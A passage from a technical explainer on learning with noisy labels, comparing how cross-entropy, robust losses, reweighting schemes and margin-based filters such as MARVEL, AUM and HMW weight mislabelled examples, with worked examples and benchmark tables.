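For the bird labelled "dog", the direction is −0.953 for the bird logit, 1 for dog and −0.047 for cat. The weight under cross-entropy is 0.886. Multiplying the direction by this weight gives −0.844, 0.886 and −0.042, which is the earlier gradient with its signs reversed, because training moves against the gradient.

Cross-entropy is −ln p, with slope −1/p, so its weight is 1 − p. Mean absolute error sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. This gives 2(1 − p), or 1 − p without the constant factor, with slope −1 and weight p(1 − p). Generalised cross-entropy is (1 − p^q)/q, with slope −p^(q−1), so its weight is p^q(1 − p). Setting q to 1 gives mean absolute error, and as q approaches 0 the loss approaches cross-entropy. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and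 Fieguth, 2025) gives 0.7 as the usual setting for q.

| Loss | Weight | Δ = −4 (p = 0.018) | Δ = 0 (p = 0.5) | Δ = 4 (p = 0.982) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^q(1 − p) | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Mean absolute error | p(1 − p) | 0.018 | 0.250 | 0.018 |

Once a network has begun to learn the classes, the examples with a soft margin of −4 are the most likely to be mislabelled. Relative to an example with a margin of zero, cross-entropy gives them about twice the weight, generalised cross-entropy about a fifth, and mean absolute error about a fourteenth. All three losses give little weight to examples with a margin of 4, which the network has already learned.

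Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) had earlier shown in *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting* that these losses share one gradient direction. They also noted that the gradient of generalised cross-entropy is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, so training with this loss is the same as training with cross-entropy and weighting each example by p^q. The exponent q controls the strength of the weighting.

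No convex function of the soft margin can down-weight mislabelled examples in this way. The weight is the downward slope of the loss, and a convex loss never gets steeper as the soft margin rises, so examples with low soft margins get at least as much weight as the rest. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (2026) argues that the existing generalised loss tends to underfit because it is non-convex, and proposes a convex replacement.

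The borderline case is a loss whose gradient never changes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) studies one such loss, the unhinged loss, which is the average of all the logits minus the logit of the labelled class. Mean absolute error protects the network by shrinking the gradients of misclassified examples, whereas the unhinged loss keeps the gradients of correctly classified examples large, so they continue to outweigh the wrong labels. In the ten-bird model, the mislabelled bird's margin would fall by 0.35 at every step without end. However, the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep increasing the logits.

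### The clean-to-noisy weight ratio

Ou and Zhang measured how much weight correct and wrong labels receive. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and averaged each group's weights over the whole run, counting each step in proportion to its learning rate. The clean-to-noisy weight ratio is the clean average divided by the noisy one. The table shows this ratio and the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with training on clean labels.

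| Noise | Cross-entropy: ratio | Accuracy lost | Generalised, q = 0.4: ratio | Accuracy lost | Mean absolute error: ratio | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 0.39 | 15.5 | 0.96 | 6.8 | 3.56 | 1.9 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 0.57 | 32.0 | 0.89 | 23.2 | 3.33 | 4.4 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 0.77 | 50.9 | 1.04 | 45.3 | 3.22 | 11.5 |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 0.32 | 7.1 | 0.36 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 2.2 |
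| Human, 40% | 0.53 | 28.5 | 0.72 | 21.9 | 1.32 | 10.4 |

At the lower noise rates, cross-entropy gave the average mislabelled example two to three times the weight of a correctly labelled one. For every type and rate of noise, mean absolute error had the highest ratio of the three losses and lost the least accuracy.

The ratio is less useful for comparing noise rates because it compares average weights, while training depends on total weights. For cross-entropy, the ratio doubles between 20% and 60% symmetric noise, yet the loss of accuracy more than triples. At 20% noise there are four correct labels for each wrong one, so the correct labels have 4 × 0.39 = 1.6 times the total weight of the wrong ones. At 60% there are two correct labels for every three wrong ones, and the correct labels have only 0.5 times the total weight of the wrong ones. For mean absolute error, the ratio of total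 weights falls from 14 to 2.1, so the correct labels still outweigh the wrong ones at 60% noise.

The ratio for mean absolute error falls from above 3 to between 1.0 and 1.3 under asymmetric and human noise. This fits the calibrated margins calculated earlier, which are closer together when errors concentrate on one class. A weight that depends only on the soft margin cannot separate examples with similar soft margins.

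A high ratio also does not guarantee that accuracy holds up under noise. Asymmetric generalised cross-entropy had a ratio of 2.16 at 40% symmetric noise but lost 19.9 points of accuracy. It had reached only 82.6% on clean labels, about eight points below cross-entropy, so it was probably learning too little from the correct labels as well. Ou and Zhang chose the settings to cover different shapes of weight function rather than to maximise accuracy, and they report the best of five runs.

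### How unlearned examples lose weight

At the start of training, most soft margins are negative. In that range, the weights of mean absolute error and generalised cross-entropy rise with the soft margin, so an example whose soft margin rises gains weight and the network learns it faster. As the network learns what birds look like, the soft margin of a bird mislabelled "dog" falls, so that example loses weight and counteracts the next update less.

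We can measure this effect in the ten-bird model, where the soft margin equals the margin because there are only two classes. We replace cross-entropy with mean absolute error and double the learning rate to 0.2 so that the first step is identical. The mislabelled bird's margin then falls to about −2.8 around step 65, and its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.05. Under cross-entropy, the margin fell only to −0.96 and the weight rose to 0.72.

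Ou and Zhang saw the same difference on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. The soft margins of mislabelled examples rose throughout training under cross-entropy but kept falling under the more robust losses, where mislabelled and correctly labelled examples moved further apart. The feedback can also keep the network from learning correctly labelled examples. With many classes, all soft margins start so low that mean absolute error gives hardly any example enough weight.

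Pellegrino and colleagues tested two losses that take down-weighting further. Piecewise-zero loss is cross-entropy with the loss set to zero whenever p is at or below a cut-off c, so those examples have a weight of exactly zero. Blurry loss is −p^γ ln p, and the same derivation gives its weight:

w = p^γ(1 − p)(1 + γ ln p).

The weight is negative when p is below e^(−1/γ). With γ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.135, which corresponds to a soft margin of −1.9. The bird labelled "dog" has p = 0.114 and a weight of −0.03, so training slightly lowers the predicted probability of "dog" for that picture.

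Both losses are risky at the start of training, when correctly labelled examples also have low probabilities. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each class a probability of around 0.01, so a cut-off of 0.02 would exclude most of the data. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore trained with cross-entropy for one epoch before switching to piecewise-zero loss.

They also recorded AUMs on CIFAR-100 under different losses and scored the detection of wrong labels by F1. At 10% noise, F1 rose from 0.75 with cross-entropy to 0.88 with piecewise-zero loss, but at 40% noise it fell from 0.92 to 0.89. They used the same cut-off, 0.025, at every noise rate, so a different cut-off might have avoided the drop.

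### Training time and the learning rate

Mean absolute error has a mathematical guarantee against symmetric noise, which Ghosh and colleagues proved in 2017. If we add up 1 − p over all k possible labels of an example, the total is always k − 1. Losses with a constant total are called symmetric. Let L be the loss for the correct label and η the noise rate. The expected loss over the noisy labels is then

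(1 − η)L + [η/(k − 1)] × (k − 1 − L) = [1 − ηk/(k − 1)] × L + η.

If η is below (k − 1)/k, the coefficient of L is positive, so the network that minimises the loss on correct labels also minimises it on noisy ones. With ten classes the limit is 90%, the noise rate at which the correct label stops being the most common.

However, the calculation averages over every label that an example might have received. In a real training set, each picture usually has one fixed label, which a large network can memorise. Ou and Zhang trained a network on MNIST with symmetric label noise, using mean absolute error, a constant learning rate and longer training. The network eventually overfitted the wrong labels, as it did with cross-entropy.

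Mean absolute error delays memorisation but does not prevent it, because mislabelled examples still come to dominate the updates, as they do with cross-entropy. In the ten-bird model, each correctly labelled bird has a weight of about 0.01 by step 65, a fifth of the mislabelled bird's. The mislabelled bird's margin then starts to climb, and the model memorises the label after about 180 steps, compared with 34 for cross-entropy.

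Ou and Zhang also made cross-entropy robust on MNIST by only raising or lowering the constant learning rate. They suggest that a higher rate strengthens the regularising effect of training on random batches. A lower rate slows learning, so the correct examples keep their weight for longer. Lowering the rate resembles early stopping, since a slow enough network does not reach the memorisation phase before training ends. MNIST is an easy dataset, and a rate low enough to avoid memorisation could leave a network undertrained on a harder one.

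Late overfitting also occurs on harder data. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, tracked generalised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 with several kinds of noise. Test accuracy rose quickly at first, but under several noise types it then levelled off or fell. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, generalised cross-entropy reached a final accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 58.1% for cross-entropy. On the noisiest human labels, it reached 75.3%, compared with 61.8%. With 40% asymmetric noise, it did slightly worse than cross-entropy, at 72.8% against 73.6%.

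One of Hu and Ma's own losses reached 87.5%, 82.0% and 80.7% in the same three tests. Part of this loss compares the labelled class with each other class separately, dividing the labelled class's probability by the sum of the two classes' probabilities. This ratio is the sigmoid of the labelled class's logit minus the other class's logit, and the smallest of these differences is the margin. The loss therefore uses information about individual classes that the soft margin merges into one number.

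### Choosing the weight directly

If a loss affects training only through its weight function, we can choose the weight function and skip the loss. Wang and colleagues call this derivative manipulation. They keep the direction of the cross-entropy gradient and replace its weight, 1 − p, with

w = exp[β p^λ (1 − p)].

For positive β and λ, the weight peaks at p = λ/(λ + 1), which corresponds to a soft margin of ln λ. Raising λ moves the peak towards easier examples, and raising β makes it sharper. With β = 0, all examples have equal weight. Since p is the sigmoid of the soft margin, the weight is again a function of the soft margin.

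This weight can be much flatter than that of mean absolute error. On Clothing1M, Wang and colleagues used λ = 1 and β = 2, which gives a weight of 1.65 at a soft margin of 0 and 1.04 at −4 or 4. Test accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 71.7% for cross-entropy and 39.7% for mean absolute error, whose weight also peaks at a soft margin of 0. So the height of the peak relative to the rest of the curve matters as well as its position.

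On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, derivative manipulation with λ = 0.5 reached 61.0% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for generalised cross-entropy and 53.2% for cross-entropy. It also kept 69.3% on clean labels, where generalised cross-entropy fell to 63.6%. At the highest asymmetric noise level, λ = 1 did better, with 63.3% against 60.3% for cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues fixed the random seed, so small differences may not be reliable. They also tuned the settings on trusted labels, which many users do not have.

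### Weights within a mini-batch

Each weight so far depends only on its own example. In *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, Kumar and Amid (2021) instead choose the weights for each mini-batch together. The weights are non-negative, add up to 1, and minimise the weighted loss, with a limit on how far they can move from equal weights. Without that limit, the example with the lowest loss would get all the weight.

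If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, sets the limit, the solution has a closed form:

w(i) = exp(−ℓ(i)/λ) / [sum of exp(−ℓ(j)/λ) over the batch].

Here λ is a new parameter, unrelated to the one in derivative manipulation. A smaller λ makes the weighting stronger. With cross-entropy, exp(−ℓ/λ) equals p^(1/λ), so the weight is

w(i) = p(i)^(1/λ) / [sum of p(j)^(1/λ) over the batch].

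The numerator of each example's weight depends only on that example's soft margin, and the denominator is the same for the whole batch. Kumar and Amid hold the weights fixed during the gradient step, so the step also includes the cross-entropy factor 1 − p. The total weight is therefore proportional to p^(1/λ)(1 − p), which is the weight function of generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/λ, up to the batch's common factor.

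Take a batch with three correctly labelled birds at p = 0.844 and one mislabelled bird at p = 0.114. With λ = 1, the correct examples get a weight of 0.32 each and the mislabelled one gets 0.04, instead of an equal 0.25 each. With λ = 2, the weights are 0.30 and 0.11. If all four probabilities were equally low, as they might be early in training, every weight would stay at 0.25. The denominator prevents the weights from all vanishing together, as they can with mean absolute error.

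Other measures of difference give other weight functions. Reversing the Kullback–Leibler divergence makes the weight proportional to 1/(ℓ + μ), where μ controls the strength. This weight falls much more slowly than the first formula's, dropping by a factor of 4.9 between soft margins of 4 and −4 with μ = 1, compared with 55 for the first formula with λ = 1. The Pearson divergence makes the weight proportional to μ − ℓ and sets it to zero when the loss exceeds μ. With cross-entropy, ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−Δ)), so these weights also depend only on the soft margin, apart from quantities shared by the batch.

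Kumar and Amid tested the first formula with a ResNet-18 and tuned its strength on validation data with the same noise as the training set. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | Mini-batch weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 78.6 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 36.9 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 76.7 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 43.3 | 60.5 |
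| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 45.8 | 62.4 |

On clean CIFAR-100 labels, the weights reduce accuracy by less than half a point. On Clothing1M, a version with a different divergence scored 70.5%, compared with 70.3% for cross-entropy, a difference within the variation between runs. The large gains on artificial noise did not appear with these real labels. The method stores nothing between steps, so it adds little computation, but each weight depends on a single noisy measurement of the soft margin.

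## Weights from the last few epochs

A margin from a single epoch can be misleading. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, a vision transformer's predictions differed from 8.8% of the labels in the original CIFAR-100, which had no added noise, after two epochs of training. Removing every example with a negative margin at that point would have discarded thousands of images, most of them probably labelled correctly. MARVEL ("margins via early learning"), which Lin and Bradic proposed in 2021, removes an example only after its margin has been negative for several epochs in a row.

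### How MARVEL removes examples

MARVEL has two settings: the length of the warm-up and the wait period W, which is the number of consecutive negative margins that leads to removal. Training then goes as follows:

1. During the warm-up, train with cross-entropy and equal weights.
2. After the warm-up, record every example's margin in each epoch. Training computes the logits anyway, so this adds almost no computation.
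3. If an example's last W margins are all negative, set its weight to 0. Otherwise leave the weight at 1.
4. Once a weight is 0, keep it there for the rest of training.

The warm-up should end around the start of the apex phase, when the margin is most informative. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Lin and Bradic used a warm-up of 30 epochs and a wait period of 8. Margins from the warm-up do not count towards the wait period, so the first removals come after epoch 38. They also divide each weight by the sum of the weights in its mini-batch, so removal does not shrink the training step.

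A long run of negative margins distinguishes mislabelled examples from hard clean ones better than a single epoch does. Suppose that a mislabelled example has a negative margin in 90% of epochs and a hard clean example in 50%, with each epoch independent of the others. Over 20 epochs, the mislabelled example has an 86% chance of at least one run of eight negative margins, while the hard clean one has less than a 3% chance. Real margins are not independent, because an example that the network misclassifies in one epoch is likely to be misclassified in the next. Hard clean examples are therefore more likely to have such a run than this calculation suggests. If the network misclassifies a clean example in 90% of epochs, the rule cannot distinguish it from the mislabelled one.

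A single positive margin restarts the count, which can also protect a wrong label. *SELF* (2019), which describes another filtering method, reports that predictions for mislabelled examples tend to fluctuate. If a picture of a cat is labelled "tiger", training on that label regularly pulls the prediction back to "tiger".

Lin and Bradic tested the rule on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For trucks and cars with 20% symmetric noise, the network misclassified the vast majority of the mislabelled pictures in all of the first five epochs of the apex phase. For cats and dogs with 40% asymmetric noise, it misclassified only about a sixth of the mislabelled pictures in all five epochs, but also very few of the correctly labelled ones.

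Removal continues after those five epochs. On trucks and cars, only about 10% of the mislabelled pictures remained after a few more epochs, and hardly any correctly labelled ones had been removed. On cats and dogs, half of the mislabelled pictures were eventually removed, and more than 85% of the correctly labelled ones remained. If 40% of one class and none of the other had wrong labels, this would remove about 1,000 of 2,000 mislabelled pictures and up to 1,200 of 8,000 correctly labelled ones. The noise rate would fall from 20% to about 13%, but up to 55% of the removed pictures would have been correctly labelled.

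The rule worked much better with ten classes and symmetric noise. At a noise rate of 60%, MARVEL kept around 90% of the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and only 7% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels. It therefore removed about 95% of the mislabelled ones.

### A maximum against zero, or an average against a cut-off

Requiring W negative margins in a row is the same as requiring the largest of them to be negative. An example stays in the training set as long as

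max[margin at epoch t, margin at epoch t − 1, …, margin at epoch t − W + 1] ≥ 0.

AUM instead averages the margins from the start of training and compares the average with a cut-off learned from threshold samples. The two tests can disagree in either direction. The table gives three invented examples, each with a history of four epochs. The AUM cut-off is −1.8, the margin calculated earlier for threshold samples at 40% noise with ten classes.

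| Example | Margins | Average | AUM | Maximum | MARVEL, W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label, errors spread over all classes | −2.8, −2.5, −2.6, −2.5 | −2.6 | Remove | −2.5 | Remove |
| Wrong label, all errors to one class | −0.5, −0.3, −0.4, −0.4 | −0.4 | Keep | −0.3 | Remove |
| Right label, learned late | −5.0, −4.0, −3.0, 0.5 | −2.9 | Remove | 0.5 | Keep |

The second row shows that when errors concentrate on one class, the mislabelled examples have higher margins than the threshold samples, which is why AUM works poorly in this case. Pleiss and colleagues gave the same explanation when they found that AUM missed many wrong labels at asymmetric noise rates of 30% and 40%.

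Zero is a better cut-off here because a calibrated network gives wrong labels negative margins, however the errors are distributed, as long as no wrong label is more common than the right one. But when the margins are only 0.4 on either side of zero, small fluctuations change their sign, so the rule needs margins from several epochs.

In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) tested AUM and two other filters on satellite and aerial images. Asymmetric noise that spread each class's errors over several other classes was about as easy to detect as uniform noise. When the errors went to only a few classes, precision and recall fell at almost every noise level. So concentrated errors, rather than asymmetry itself, make the noise harder to detect, as the calibrated margins suggest.

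The methods also differ in when they remove examples. AUM decides once about each example, after its detection runs are finished, and then a new network trains on the remaining data. MARVEL removes examples while it trains the final network, so each round of removal leaves cleaner data for the next epoch. *Step-E* (2025) gradually removes examples with high losses during training, and on the human labels of CIFAR-100N this did better than filtering them once. The result supports gradual removal in general, though Step-E uses the loss instead of a series of margins.

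### MARVEL+

MARVEL gives every remaining example the same weight. MARVEL+ uses the same removal rule but also varies the weights of the examples that remain. In each epoch, let μ be the median of the margins and σ² their variance. An example with margin m then gets the weight

w(m) = exp[−(m − μ)² / (2σ²)] if m ≤ μ,

w(m) = e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 if m > μ.

Below the median, the weight follows the left half of a Gaussian curve, so σ acts as the strength parameter and is determined by the data. Above the median, the weight is constant and equal to that of an example one standard deviation below the median.

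The table shows the weights for a median of 2 and a variance of 3. Training also multiplies the gradient by the cross-entropy factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the labelled class. The last column gives the weight times this factor for a two-class network, where p is the sigmoid of the margin.

| Margin | MARVEL+ weight | Cross-entropy factor, 1 − p | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | e^(−1/2) = 0.607 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
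| 2 | e^0 = 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 0 | e^(−4/6) = 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.257 |
| −1 | e^(−9/6) = 0.223 | 0.731 | 0.163 |
| −3 | e^(−25/6) = 0.016 | 0.953 | 0.015 |

Only examples with margins between 0.27 and 2 get a weight above 0.607. Lin and Bradic want these moderately hard examples to count for more than the easy ones. The network learns the rough appearance of each class from easy examples, and it has already done so by the end of the warm-up. Examples closer to the decision boundary help it refine that boundary. This reverses curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and adds harder ones later.

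The product shows that cross-entropy alone already gives easy examples very little influence, so the reweighting matters more for examples with negative margins. Under cross-entropy, the example with a margin of −3 would have the largest gradient in the table, but MARVEL+ reduces it to about the level of the example with a margin of 4. It does this as soon as the warm-up ends and does not require a run of negative margins first. A low weight can rise again in a later epoch, since only a weight of exactly 0 is permanent.

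The formula has a jump at the median. With μ = 2, a margin of 1.99 gives a weight of almost 1, while a margin of 2.01 gives 0.607. Lin and Bradic chose the median because it is a robust measure of the centre. The margins roughly follow a normal distribution, so many examples lie close to the median.

But the median is taken over mislabelled examples as well. If the noise rate is 80% and the mislabelled examples have the lowest margins, the median falls among them. The mislabelled examples just below it then get a weight near 1, while every correctly labelled example gets 0.607. On CIFAR-10 at this noise rate, MARVEL+ had a wait period of 26 epochs, so removal could not correct the problem for some time.

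### Why margins shift once removal begins

Removing mislabelled examples from the training set reduces the conflict between the gradients of the remaining examples, and the network becomes more confident. In a test on cats and dogs, with 30% of one class and 10% of the other mislabelled, Lin and Bradic found that the margins of all examples rose quickly after removal began. More than 95% of the margins were positive after epoch 50, so a positive margin was little help in judging whether a label was right.

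MARVEL+ adjusts to the shift because it compares each margin with the current median. Suppose that every margin in the table rises by 3. The example that had a margin of −3 now has a margin of 0, which is high enough to avoid removal. Plain MARVEL would give it a weight of 1, but MARVEL+ still gives it a weight of 0.016 because the median has risen to 5. Plain MARVEL therefore removes most examples soon after the warm-up, and mislabelled examples that remain after this period are likely to stay.

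Negative margins also disappear without any removal, because the network memorises the labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, 39.5% of the margins were negative after two epochs on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, where 39.4% of the labels were wrong. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, only 0.6% were negative. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, so it fitted the new labels much faster than a network trained from scratch. In this setting, MARVEL would probably have found almost nothing to remove after a 30-epoch warm-up.

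### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For their main comparison, Lin and Bradic trained a ResNet-32 five times in each setting. The warm-up lasted 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100, and they chose the wait period without using clean labels. For asymmetric noise, they arranged the classes in a circle and moved a fixed share of each class's labels to the next class. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The oracle was trained only on correctly labelled examples.

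| Dataset and noise | Cross-entropy | AUM | MARVEL | MARVEL+ | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 72.2 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 29.0 | 54.4 | 52.1 | 48.4 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 20% | 81.9 | 89.7 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 62.5 | 58.7 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 50.5 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
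| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 17.2 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.9 | 51.3 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 20% | 60.5 | 59.7 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 44.8 | 40.2 | 60.6 | 59.5 | 65.1 |

The largest difference is on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, where MARVEL beats AUM by more than 30 points and comes within a point of the oracle. The best of the other methods, a loss function based on information theory, reached 84.0%. MARVEL also did well when classes were mislabelled as similar ones, such as trucks labelled "car" and deer labelled "horse". With 40% of the labels in the affected classes wrong, a ResNet-34 reached 90.6% with MARVEL and 76.1% with cross-entropy.

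AUM's reported accuracy in the 40% asymmetric setting is lower than cross-entropy's, but the two figures come from different experiments. Lin and Bradic ran cross-entropy themselves and copied the AUM result from Pleiss and colleagues, whose own cross-entropy network reached only 56.3%. AUM removal improved on that by 2.4 points. Pleiss and colleagues got a better result than AUM, 65.2%, by giving each example a random weight that was redrawn every epoch and carried no information about the labels.

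The different training schedules matter more for the small gaps. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, MARVEL leads AUM by 67.5% to 65.5%, and Lin and Bradic's oracle leads Pleiss and colleagues' oracle by 67.6% to 64.5%. Neither oracle had to detect wrong labels, so the schedule alone could explain MARVEL's lead. It cannot explain the 30-point gap on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, where the two oracles differ by less than a point.

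At 80% symmetric noise, AUM is slightly ahead on both datasets, but the differences are smaller than the variation between MARVEL's runs, which had a standard deviation of 4.2 points on CIFAR-10. Lin and Bradic suggest that MARVEL removes too many examples at this noise rate, and that a mislabelled picture can still help the network learn useful features. Kröber and colleagues saw a similar problem at 70% noise, where AUM and another filter sometimes left less than 10% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the oracle reached 83.5% with only a fifth of the data, so a small training set cannot fully explain MARVEL's result. MARVEL must also have kept wrong labels or removed many correct ones.

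The gains were smaller on labels from the web. MARVEL raised accuracy over cross-entropy from 73.1% to 74.5% on the 50-class part of WebVision, and from 63.9% to 67.2% on 100,000 images from Clothing1M. AUM's gains over its own baseline were 1.6 and 2.3 points. MARVEL's large advantage under artificial asymmetric noise did not carry over to these datasets, perhaps because their errors are less concentrated.

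MARVEL+ rarely improves on MARVEL when there are many classes. In twelve settings on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was better in only two, by 0.2 points or less. It did help on difficult pairs of classes. Lin and Bradic compared the methods on two pairs, cats versus dogs and aquatic mammals versus fish (both groups of CIFAR-100 classes), with eight combinations of noise type and rate for each pair. MARVEL+ had the higher average accuracy in all 16 cases. The table shows the results when 40% of one class and 10% of the other had wrong labels.

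| Pair of classes | Cross-entropy | MARVEL | MARVEL+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks and cars | 74.4 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| Cats and dogs | 68.1 | 70.7 | 72.6 |
| Aquatic mammals and fish | 68.0 | 71.4 | 74.0 |

Some of these gains are no larger than the standard deviation between runs, but their direction is consistent. It is unclear why they disappear with more classes.

### The case for and against permanent removal

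Permanently removing an example prevents the network from memorising its label later. The ten-bird model trained with cross-entropy memorises the wrong label at step 34. If we delete the mislabelled bird at step 8 and otherwise train as before, the other nine birds keep raising the weight on the shared feature. By step 34 the deleted bird has a margin of about −2.5, and nothing in the model can raise that margin again. Lin and Bradic saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise. The share of memorised labels fell when MARVEL began to remove examples, while it kept rising under the other methods.

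Letting weights recover would bring back some of this danger, because a mislabelled example might return and be memorised. But permanent removal also discards useful evidence. The network no longer trains on a removed example, so it cannot memorise that example's label. If the margin later becomes positive, the change must come from what the network has learned from other examples, which makes it stronger evidence that the label is correct than a positive margin on an example still in training. MARVEL could check these margins with little extra computation, but it never restores a removed example, even a clean one.

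Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Filtering*, do let excluded examples return. They store the last three predictions for each example and leave the example out of the next epoch if its prediction matched the label and then stopped matching. They repeat this test on the whole dataset each epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of each class's labels changed to one other class, a ResNet-18 reached 89.9% accuracy, close to MARVEL's 89.4%. However, the networks differ, and Wei and colleagues also penalise overconfident predictions. Without that penalty, accuracy was about 86%. As written, their rule also keeps an example whose predictions failed to match its label in all three epochs, which MARVEL would count as evidence against the label.

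The share of correctly labelled examples lost to permanent removal depends on the data. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) reverses MARVEL's test. It records when the network first predicts an example's label for several epochs in a row, permanently removes the examples that take longest, and trains again from scratch. Reducing the noise rate from 40% to 20% removed 0.33% of the correctly labelled examples on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, and 7.96% on CIFAR-100 with image-dependent noise. Some of the correctly labelled examples it removed belonged to rare subclasses.

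Allowing discarded examples to return may also not help rare classes. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), a selection method called DISC discarded every correctly labelled example of one class early in training. MARVEL could do the same if the network still confused a rare class with a common one after the warm-up, since all the rare examples would then have negative margins. The network would have no correct examples of that class left to learn from, so the discarded examples' margins would probably stay negative even if the rule allowed them to return.

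## Weights from the whole margin history

MARVEL uses only the last few margins. If the network memorises a wrong label before the warm-up ends, the margin is positive by then and MARVEL may never remove the example. An average over the whole run, such as AUM, still includes the negative margins from before the network memorised the label. Two later methods turn such averages into weights between 0 and 1 and update the weights while the classifier trains. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed Hyperspherical Margin Weighting (HMW) in *Learning with Noisy Labels Using Hyperspherical Margin Weighting* and tested it on images. Sosea and Caragea (2026) proposed Label-Aware Noise Elimination (LANE) in *LANE* and tested it on text.

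### The runner-up gap

HMW combines the margin with another measurement, which we can call the runner-up gap:

runner-up gap = largest logit among the other classes − next-largest logit among the other classes.

For the bird with logits 3, 1 and 0, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1 if the label is "bird" and 3 − 0 = 3 if it is "dog". Subtracting the gap from the margin gives 1 for the correct label and −5 for the wrong one. These values differ by 6, while the margins alone differ by 4.

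The gap is large for a mislabelled example because the correct class is among the other classes, and its logit is much higher than the rest. Zhang and colleagues plotted the logits of individual examples during training. The two highest logits among the other classes stayed close together for correctly labelled examples, including hard ones, but not for mislabelled ones. They suggest that a hard picture resembles several classes, so several of the other logits are similar.

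For the calibrated network described earlier, the runner-up gap helps when the noise is symmetric. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, each wrong label has a probability of about 4.4%, so a correctly labelled bird has a gap of 0 and a mislabelled one has a gap of ln(0.6/0.044) = 2.6. If all the errors go to "dog" instead, the leading class other than the label has a probability of 0.4 for a correctly labelled bird and 0.6 for a mislabelled one, and the remaining classes are close to zero. Both gaps are then very large and differ by only 0.4. The runner-up gap therefore separates correct from wrong labels least well under this kind of noise, as does the margin.

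### Angles instead of logits

Apart from a constant, a logit is the inner product of two vectors: the features that the network has computed for the picture and the last layer's weights for the class. It equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. HMW ignores the lengths and converts the cosine into a distance:

distance = (1 − cosine) / 2.

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. Without their lengths, the vectors are points on a high-dimensional sphere, hence "hyperspherical". Zhang and colleagues chose angles because earlier work had found them more robust to label noise. Using angles also keeps the distance between 0 and 1, whereas logits can keep growing as the vectors get longer. A strength parameter therefore keeps roughly the same meaning throughout training.

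A small distance corresponds to a large logit, so the signs change. Let a be the smallest distance among the other classes minus the distance of the labelled class, and let g be the difference between the two smallest distances among the other classes. In each epoch, an example gets the score

score = ½ × [1/(1 + e^(−αa)) + e^(−βg)].

The sigmoid term is near 1 when the labelled class is clearly the closest and near 0 when another class is clearly closer. The exponential term is 1 when the runner-up gap is zero and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. The strength parameters α and β set how sharply the terms fall, and Zhang and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 100.

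The table shows four invented cases with three classes and α = β = 10. The first two cases use the same picture with different labels.

| Picture and label | Distance to bird, dog, cat | a | g | Sigmoid term | Exponential term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bird, "bird" | 0.20, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Clear bird, "dog" | 0.20, 0.50, 0.55 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
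| Bird resembling all three classes, "bird" | 0.42, 0.40, 0.43 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Bird resembling a dog, "bird" | 0.35, 0.30, 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

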